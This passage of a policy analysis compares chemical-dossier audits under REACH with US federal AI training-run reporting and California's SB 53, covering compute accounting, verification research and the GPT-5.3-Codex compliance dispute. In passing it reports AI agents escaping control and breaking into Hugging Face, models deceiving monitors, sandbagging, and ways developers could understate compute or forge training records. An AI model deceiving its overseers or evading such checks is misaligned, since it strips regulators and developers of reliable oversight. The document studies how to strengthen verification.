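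The unit of counting causes more confusion. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) gives an average of 24% non-compliant, but that is a share of entries on particular endpoints, and one dossier has many entries. CIRS's *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant* reports that the analysis covered eight endpoints in 500 dossiers, with 46% failing on ecotoxicity and only 9% on reproductive toxicity. If each of eight entries had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of dossiers with at least one fault would be

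1 − 0.76^8 ≈ 89%.

Faults probably cluster in carelessly prepared dossiers, which would make the real share lower, but it can't be much below the 46% that failed on ecotoxicity alone. So the German average of 24% and ECHA's rates of 69% and 91% are closer than they look. It seems safe to conclude that a large share of the dossiers that passed the completeness check had at least one substantive fault. A more exact figure for all dossiers would require fully checking a random sample.

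These rates measure how often evidence was missing or inadequate. A chemical with a poor dossier may be harmless, but nobody can tell from the dossier. Industrial users also rely on registration data when they decide how to protect their workers, so a gap in the data can leave workers poorly protected before any official notices it.

### What happens to a deficient dossier

ECHA said in 2018 that a large majority of companies fix their dossiers once they receive a decision. National authorities are responsible for enforcing decisions against the rest. According to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, which summarises ECHA's own paper, the agency cannot revoke a registration on the ground that the company ignored a final evaluation decision. The campaign group EEB (2025) objects that substances with non-compliant dossiers stay on the market although nobody has shown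 that they are safe.

ECHA can revoke a registration that turns out to be incomplete, but it has rarely done so. EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* (2017) describes a campaign against companies that had left out toxicity data because the study "was not ready". ECHA demanded the missing data for 39 registrations, and the companies adequately updated 35 of them by the deadline. ECHA revoked two, both from the same company. Two campaigns in 2016 led to three revocations in all. By comparison, *2900 UK REACH registrations revoked* reports that Brexit ended about 2,900 UK registrations, regardless of data quality.

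The response in that campaign suggests that companies act quickly when they could lose access to the market. Compliance checks aren't directly comparable, because a company may need to commission a new study to satisfy a compliance decision, whereas some of the studies in that campaign may already have been under way. Still, a company caught skipping an expensive study may only have to supply what it was already required to submit. Unless a national authority adds a fine, that penalty is unlikely to meet the deterrence condition p × F > g.

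The Commission considered letting ECHA revoke registrations for persistent non-compliance. In *Revocation of registration numbers subject to a transparent legal process*, the industry association Cefic said revocation should wait until any appeal was over and should not affect past sales. The Commission abandoned the wider reform of REACH in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

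A faulty dossier could sit unexamined for years. At the end of 2023, 13 years after the first deadline, ECHA still hadn't checked around 70% of the registrations above 100 tonnes. If it had spread its checks evenly over those years, each registration would have had a little over a 2% chance of being checked in any given year. Companies must also update their dossiers on their own initiative when they learn of new risks, but many don't. According to Food Packaging Forum, ECHA's five-year review found in 2019 that 55% of companies had no system for updates and 18% were in breach of the duty.

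It is less clear whether the higher audit share has improved the dossiers. The rise from 69% to 91% doesn't show that they got worse, because ECHA may have chosen different dossiers and examined them more thoroughly. Cefic began a voluntary programme in 2019, the year the Commission and ECHA announced the higher target, and reports that companies re-evaluated 2,514 dossiers in 2024. Companies may have been responding to the threat of an audit, but the bad publicity from the German study may have had the same effect, and re-evaluating a dossier isn't the same as correcting it. ECHA's latest five-year report still lists data quality and late updates among the main problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

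### Why chemicals are comparatively easy to audit

A registered substance generally keeps the same composition from year to year. If ECHA orders a missing toxicity test 13 years after registration, the result also applies to what the company sold in the meantime, provided the composition hasn't changed. Companies must tell ECHA if the composition changes. An AI developer, by contrast, can retrain a model between filing and audit.

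REACH also requires companies to use test methods that the Commission or ECHA recognises, so a second laboratory that repeats a test on a fresh sample should get a similar result. REACH lists the required tests by tonnage. An official can therefore see that a study is missing without first deciding whether the substance is safe, and can order the company to do the study at its own expense.

Audits are much harder when a company has replaced the standard test with an argument. According to BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, the report on the project's first part, most of the dossiers that the German reviewers classed as "complex" relied on data from another substance or on reasons for leaving a test out. Specialists who had the dossiers and a fixed list of requirements often couldn't decide whether those arguments were good enough.

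## The United States, 2023–2025: quarterly reports on training runs

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first American duty to report on frontier training runs. Unlike European chemicals law, which lists the tests a registration needs, the order did not list the tests a report needed. President Donald Trump ended the duty in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished writing permanent rules for it.

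### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing a potential "dual-use foundation model". This term meant a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons. The requirement's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

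These companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how the companies secured those weights. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model or try to make it do harm, and explain what they had done in response.

The order set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until Commerce chose other figures. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

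Under the order, NIST, the federal standards institute, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, but had nothing to report on subjects they had not tested.

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is better known for export controls. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) notes that the public knows little about how these confidential exchanges worked. A later letter from the software trade association SIIA (2024) gives some hints. SIIA asked BIS to put less weight on a "pause" in development and to recognise that outside evaluators can't usually decide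 whether a model is fit for release, so the survey had probably covered both topics.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the survey a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a developer would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The rule would apply to American companies, including their foreign branches, to citizens and permanent residents, and to anyone else located in the United States. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order. The developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A developer that no longer had such activities would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

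Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. If the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, planned in spring to start training on 1 September, it would report the run in its April notice. BIS could have answers to its questions by mid-May, more than three months before training began. But if the developer decided on the run just after filing its April notice and started on 20 April, it would not have to report the run until 15 July, after 86 of the 100 days of training. Its answers to BIS's questions would be due on 14 August at the earliest, about two weeks after the run had finished. The first case is more typical because companies usually plan runs of this size well in advance, but the rule did not require the developer to wait before starting training.

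### No power to stop a run

Neither the order's reporting duty nor the proposed rule allowed the government to stop a training run. The rule contained no approval step and no safety standard that a run could fail. Another part of section 4.2 gave Commerce emergency economic powers, but only for planned rules on cloud providers with foreign customers. Those providers would have had to report large training runs by foreigners. The quarterly reports might still have led to restrictions under other laws. The law firm Freshfields expected them to inform new export controls (*US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements*, 2024).

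The official reasons for collecting the information concerned supply as much as danger. According to the Federal Register notice, the government needed to know whether to stimulate the development of such models, whether the armed forces could rely on them, and whether enemies could misuse them. The emphasis on supply follows from the choice of law, since the Defense Production Act is meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defence.

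BIS could send back an incomplete answer as often as it liked, much as the European Chemicals Agency does with an incomplete dossier, but the rule set out no procedure for an answer that was complete but false. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony. BIS therefore had legal grounds for an audit, but the rule didn't say how often audits would happen or what would trigger one. The maximum penalty in BIS's industry surveys is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the $60 million that Kestrel's developer could gain from releasing a month early. The threat of prison may have been a stronger deterrent, but only for people who expected BIS to check.

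### Objections from campaigners and industry

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the rule but thought it would leave BIS with too little to judge. The institute asked for five changes in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024).

A model can show an unexpected dangerous ability days after a quarterly notice, so Chaudhry wanted companies to report such discoveries within a week. He also wanted every notice to describe the company's existing safeguards, because a list of planned runs is of little use to an official who doesn't know how well the company protects its models.

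Companies tend to report red-team results as averages and may discard odd results as one-offs, but a single success in a test on biological weapons could matter more than the average. Chaudhry asked for the raw data, including the outliers, and for anonymous profiles of the testers. A reassuring result in biology is weak evidence if the testers aren't biologists, and officials might want to examine results more closely if the company pays the testers.

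His remaining proposals would have given BIS evidence from outside the company's report. Employees would have a confidential channel to BIS, chip-makers and data centres would report large chip sales and holdings to a registry, and the chips might later confirm their location and use. These seem the most valuable of the five, because all the other information required by the rule came from the company under review.

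Industry groups mostly objected to the workload. BIS had estimated that reporting would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The trade association CCIA (2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that a company would have to coordinate its computing, modelling and red-team staff, the people who forecast customers' demand, and the lawyers. The Chamber wanted annual reports.

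The estimate may well have been too low, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, and BIS expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to cross the threshold. Annual reports would also have defeated much of the purpose. Kestrel's run takes 100 days, so a developer could plan, train and release it between two annual notices, unless the notices covered plans much further ahead than six months.

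The objections about security are stronger. The rule would have required companies to email BIS about models that foreign governments would like to steal. SIIA pointed out that if a company sent an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, an intruder in the inbox would have both. SIIA and CCIA asked for a safer way to submit reports. CCIA also wanted the rule to explicitly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, while SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be exempt. Both groups wanted a common method for counting compute, since two companies could otherwise report different totals for the same run.

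### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, in an order that also cancelled many other Biden policies. The White House notified Congress in March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, *House Document 119-28* (2025). Because a president's order had created the reporting duty, another president could end it without a vote in Congress.

The law firm Mintz (2025) suggested that week that the new administration might not finalise the reporting rule, and the administration never finalised it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists the rule as proposed, and Commerce doesn't seem to have published a formal withdrawal.

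The episode produced little evidence on whether such reports work. Officials have never published how many runs companies reported or whether anyone checked their answers. Companies may have had hardly any runs to report, since BIS noted in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials could have checked a report at least partly by arithmetic.

### Counting the operations twice

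An auditor can estimate a run's compute from the model or from the machines. For each token in training, a standard dense model performs about six operations per parameter, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, when the software works out how to adjust the weights. This figure, like the proposed rule, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. An engineer who counted them as one would report half the compute.

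Suppose Kestrel's developer stops pre-training after 68 days instead of the planned 100, with 26 trillion tokens processed. The model has 600 billion parameters, so

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.6 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^25 operations.

The machines give nearly the same answer. The developer used 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 68 days, or 5.9 million seconds, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 40%:

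40,000 × (5.9 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

Both results are just below 10^26. Whether the run stays below the threshold depends on what else the developer includes.

| What the developer counts, adding one item at a time | Running total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 26 trillion tokens | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the weights on 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts | 9.9 × 10^25 |
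| Generating those attempts | 1.01 × 10^26 |
| Repeated calculations in pre-training | 1.32 × 10^26 |

The last item is the largest. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they do this throughout the model, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Engineers commonly exclude the repeated operations when they quote utilisation, because the repeats don't train the model further. The proposed rule covered any run "using" more than 10^26 operations, and on a literal reading the repeats count. A developer could therefore honestly defend a total of either 9.4 × 10^25 or 1.32 × 10^26 operations for the same model.

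A forecast is less certain still. For the original plan of 100 days, any utilisation between 30% and 45% would be a reasonable guess, and breakdowns might take up a tenth of the time. The run would then use between 9.2 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A rule that covers planned runs should probably require developers to report whenever the upper estimate crosses the threshold, because an unnecessary notice is a small burden.

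Counting all of a model's parameters can cause a much larger error, because many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to the developer's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a total 18 times too high.

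The same technical report gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, on chips with the H100's peak speed. The two methods agree if the chips ran at 35% of that peak, which is plausible, so the published figures are consistent. But a developer could invent consistent figures, so an auditor needs records from other companies.

### Records from outside the company

A cloud provider's bill for Kestrel's 68-day training run would show about 65 million chip-hours. If the developer owned the chips, its invoices would show 5,000 servers with eight chips each. The electricity meter would show a load of roughly 50 megawatts, not counting cooling, since each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts.

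These records show the most computation the run could have used. At peak speed, 65 million chip-hours amount to 2.3 × 10^26 operations. To stay under 10^26, the developer must have used less than 43% of the peak, and an auditor can't disprove that from a bill. But a report of 10^25 operations would imply a utilisation of about 4%, and the developer would have to explain why it had used so little of the hardware it rented. An auditor can therefore use outside records to detect a report that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to settle a dispute over 30%.

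A power meter also can't distinguish one large run from a hundred small experiments, or from a service answering customers' questions. It does show when the machines were busy, so if the developer says training ended on a certain day but the load continues unchanged for another month, an auditor has reason to ask what the chips were doing.

Under the proposed rule, BIS would have had few such records for Kestrel. The rule covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s. Kestrel's 40,000 chips fall well short of that, so nobody would have had to report the cluster. They can still perform 10^26 operations in 73 days, and the developer would have had to report the run. The order's planned reports from cloud providers covered only foreign customers. To fill this gap, Chaudhry proposed that data centres report the type and number of their chips,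 and that cloud providers check the identity of large domestic customers too.

The cluster threshold was easy to misread. Nvidia advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the advertised figure by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule excluded sparsity, but Freshfields told clients that it was included, which would have halved the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The rule also didn't specify a number format, although an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more common 16-bit ones.

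### Repeating part of the training

A developer can give much stronger evidence if it keeps a training transcript, which contains the code, the settings, the data in the order they were used, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. During the run, the developer files a hash of each saved copy, a short fingerprint that will no longer match the copy if anyone alters it. An auditor then picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second copy.

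Suppose Kestrel's developer divides the planned 100-day run into 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats ten of them. This takes 1% of the original compute, or one day on the same 40,000 chips. The auditor has an 89% chance of picking at least one false interval if a fifth of them are false, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. The method is therefore much better at catching a developer who has invented much of a run than one who has hidden something small.

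Repeating a training run won't reproduce it exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and researchers have forged transcripts that fall within it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to remove the differences by calculating at higher precision and recording how the numbers were rounded. The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but it was tested on an image classifier and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

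*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less computation and addresses part of the problem. A language model temporarily does slightly better on text it has just been trained on. An auditor can check whether a saved copy of the weights shows this effect on the data that the developer claims to have used shortly before. If the effect is missing, the developer probably used other data. In experiments with GPT-2 and the small Pythia models, the paper's combined checks caught a wide variety of forgeries, including all the attacks then known from earlier work on proofs of training. The checks don't reliably catch a developer who secretly adds a little extra data, which can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The auditor also needs access to the weights and the training data, which developers are especially reluctant to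 share.

All of this assumes that the developer has declared the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for finding undeclared runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for every fingerprint they found. If an undeclared run used 1% of a country's AI chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Governments would first need to know where the chips are, and the chips would need firmware that the owner can't tamper with. Shavit lists several technical problems that must be solved before anyone could use the scheme.

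Reinforcement learning makes a transcript harder to check because much of the computation goes into generating the model's own attempts, and the auditor has to establish that the model produced them. Work from 2025 has made this check look more feasible. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) put the same question to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, on settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote some of the underlying calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

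*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a test that allows for small numerical differences and measures whether an output differs from that of a trusted copy of the model by more than they can explain. The test could detect within 300 tokens that someone had substituted a compressed version of the model. An auditor could use either method to check a sample of Kestrel's recorded attempts. But if Kestrel had searched the web or used other software during training, the auditor would also need a record of the results, because a website may have changed since.

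*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, so for the next few years auditors will probably find bills and invoices more useful than cryptography.

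### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Officials could verify the total compute used in a training run and still not know what the model can do. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models, and an example appeared within months.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions, most of them to mathematics problems. A stronger Google model had written out the reasoning, and training on another model's output is known as distillation. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, or a four-millionth of the American threshold. The original model had solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The new one solved 15, and 17 when the researchers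 made it reason for longer before answering.

The test has only thirty problems, so the last two correct answers could be luck. The increase from 8 to 15 is harder to attribute to luck, and almost none of the compute behind it appears in the new model's total, because Google used that compute to train the stronger model.

The thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model after training, which can be tiny compared with training itself. If a user has Kestrel make 1,000 attempts at a problem and write 100,000 tokens each time, this takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, less than a millionth of what the planned training run would use. For some tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the user can easily check which attempt worked, so a low success rate per attempt is no great obstacle.

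The accounting rules differ in how they treat the newer methods. Executive Order 14110 applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a total over the model's whole history. The proposed rule applied to any "training run" above that figure, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have crossed the order's threshold. Under the rule, it could have argued that these were two runs, both too small to report. CCIA had complained that the definition was unclear, although it wanted the rule to list activities that companies would not need to report.

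The rules also differ on synthetic data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, but the American definition doesn't mention it, and generating text isn't obviously a process by which a model "learns". Even in Europe, the compute used to train Google's model wouldn't count towards a model distilled from it, because the Commission excludes parent models. SIIA and CCIA recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers. Using them would have made reports easier to compare, but it would also have given the companies that had to report a say in what counted.

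A compute threshold is still useful for triggering an early notice, but lowering it to catch models like the one in *s1* wouldn't work. A law with a threshold of 2.5 × 10^19 operations would cover anyone who can rent 16 chips for half an hour.

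## California's SB 53: publish at release, answer for errors later

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months after Trump ended the federal reporting duty, and it took effect in January 2026. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 the White House called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its "minimally burdensome" policy, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

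California uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the federal order. The text in AGORA's archive counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by calling them separate runs, as it might have done under the proposed federal rule. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

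SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

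### Four documents and their deadlines

| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | What officials must do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Published at all times, reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Nothing |
| Model report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Before or at release | Nothing |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Keep it secure |
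| Incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives |

No official has to approve any of these documents, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to hold up a release. If someone at the Office of Emergency Services read Kestrel's model report on release day and thought the safeguards were poor, Kestrel would still go on sale.

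A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject and must then keep the promise.

A developer can also change the framework itself. Suppose Kestrel's developer drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 June and releases the model on 2 June. On the wording of the statute, it could publish the new framework, with its reasons for the change, as late as 1 July. Until then, anyone who compared Kestrel's model report with the published framework would be using an outdated framework.

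The model report is due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, and giving it to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count. Before then, the state depends on the internal-use summaries. If the developer sends a summary on 28 February and starts using Kestrel internally the next day, the next summary isn't due until late May, so Kestrel could write the company's code for almost three months before the state received anything about it. The developer also only has to summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk, and its own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it makes one.

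### What counts as an incident

The incident deadlines look strict, but the list of critical safety incidents is short. A developer must report:

- tampering with a model's weights, or theft of them, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

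Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copy Kestrel's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft. The gap is odd because nobody can recall stolen weights, and a warning would be most useful before the thieves use them.

Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly can report an incident later. The developer can send the 24-hour warning to the police or another suitable authority instead of the Office of Emergency Services. In the ordinary 15-day report, it has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. It may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

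LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state AI laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. California requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but this rule doesn't cover the logs an investigator would need to reconstruct what a model did. A developer could file a brief incident report on time and later delete the logs without breaching SB 53, although other laws might forbid the deletion once a lawsuit was expected.

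In an executive order of September 2026, Newsom asked experts to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include losses of control like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts are also to consider having independent organisations verify the documents that companies file under SB 53.

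### The price of a wrong report

A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a rival or campaign group that notices a violation can only report it.

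The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up could pass 10^26 operations before its revenue reached $500 million. It would then have to publish a basic model report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would face no fine under SB 53 for breaking either rule.

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a developer from a fine if it tested honestly but its elicitation was too weak to reveal what the model could do. The developer may not even have to correct the report, because the law requires a new one only for a new or substantially modified model. But a developer that kept repeating a statement it knew to be false could hardly claim to be acting in good faith.

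No such exception covers a failure to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own rules can still be liable for breaking them, even if everything it published about its compliance was honest.

The fines are small compared with what a company could gain by lying. To deter a lie, the chance of punishment times the penalty must exceed the gain (p × F > g). If each day's head start is worth $2 million, as assumed for Kestrel, the full $1 million fine deters only lies that gain less than half a day, even if detection is certain. That limit falls to six hours if officials catch half of all false reports, and to 36 minutes if they catch one in 20.

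One lie could involve several violations. By hiding a failed safety test, Kestrel's developer might make one false statement about risk and another about its compliance, publish a defective model report, and fail to follow its own framework. The maximum fines for these four violations total $4 million, while releasing the model 30 days early would bring in $60 million. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations that continue over time. If a court counted one violation for each of the 30 days, the maximum would be $30 million, half the gain.

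The smallest company that qualifies as a large developer takes in about $9.6 million a week, so the maximum fine of $1 million equals around 17 hours of its revenue. If Kestrel's developer had annual revenue of $50 billion, it would take in that amount in under 11 minutes. A fine might still hurt such a company by establishing publicly that it had lied, which could make it lose customers and help other people sue. But those effects are hard to predict, and the company might reasonably expect to survive them.

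### Employees as a source of evidence

Because the maximum fine is fixed, California has to rely on making detection more likely, and the law's whistleblower protections are probably its best way to do that. An employee told regulators about Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and an AI company's staff are similarly well placed to know about a hidden test.

SB 53 bans developers from preventing or punishing reports by a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer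 accused in a report does not receive that report.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This demanding standard gives the employee a much better chance in court. The employee can also ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

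SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard that Kestrel had failed a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Trust but verify

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, and convened a group of experts to suggest an alternative. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

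Companies design their own risk management and, in return, disclose the evidence behind it so that the government can check it. In October 2026, AEI argued that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule written for the models of 2024 might require tests that no longer reveal much. A developer can revise its framework in weeks, and SB 53 makes the revised version binding without new legislation.

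This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker one against prior approval, since an agency could also approve or reject a model under a flexible standard. The flexibility also has a drawback, because each company decides how demanding its own obligations will be. If Kestrel's developer promises never to release a model that fails a named cyberattack test, an outsider can see whether it kept its word. A breach would be very hard to prove if the developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards, so a company worried about fines has a reason to be vague.

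*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement the law, lists the level of detail required in the frameworks among the important choices California still has to make. Requiring more detail would make breaches easier to prove, but it might also lead companies to make precise promises that are easy to keep. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

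The paper also recommends that California decide how to sort incident reports by urgency. This may not have mattered much so far, because so few events qualify. But OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a wider definition had covered even half of those events, the Office of Emergency Services would have received about 40 reports from one company, each perhaps a paragraph long. It would have needed someone who could tell a serious escape from a misconfigured test.

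Checking the companies' claims is the least developed part of the scheme. The study concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The statute gives officials no right to enter a laboratory, run their own tests on a model or demand its logs. The Office of Emergency Services can compare documents, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but nobody is required to test whether a model report is true.

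The advocacy group ARI said SB 53 lacks any "systematic way to verify compliance", and its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 have largely matched that prediction.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it might enable significant cyber harm. Within five days, the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law.

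Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards its framework called for on models with high cyber risk. Those safeguards were meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

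Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have settled its meaning before the release. That seems like good practice, because a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can wait until it appears to break the rule to explain what it meant. But a court would still have to decide what the original wording required, and outsiders can't choose the strictest reading either.

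Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it depends on a claim about what the model can't do. OpenAI based this claim on proxy evaluations (substitute tests) and its own experts' judgement, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards, since the benchmarks may not measure what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy.

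The good-faith exception would probably help OpenAI if the attorney general accused it of making a false statement, but it wouldn't apply to a charge that the company had failed to follow its framework. The attorney general's office refused to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty against OpenAI over the model had become public by mid-November.

The episode is some evidence for making companies publish their reports. An outside group could compare the framework with the system card because both were public, and it raised a serious question in less than a week. Companies' answers to the Commerce Department under the federal order were confidential, so nobody outside government could have done the same with them. But publication didn't settle the question, because OpenAI held the evidence about autonomy and SB 53 didn't entitle the Midas Project or the Office of Emergency Services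 to see it.

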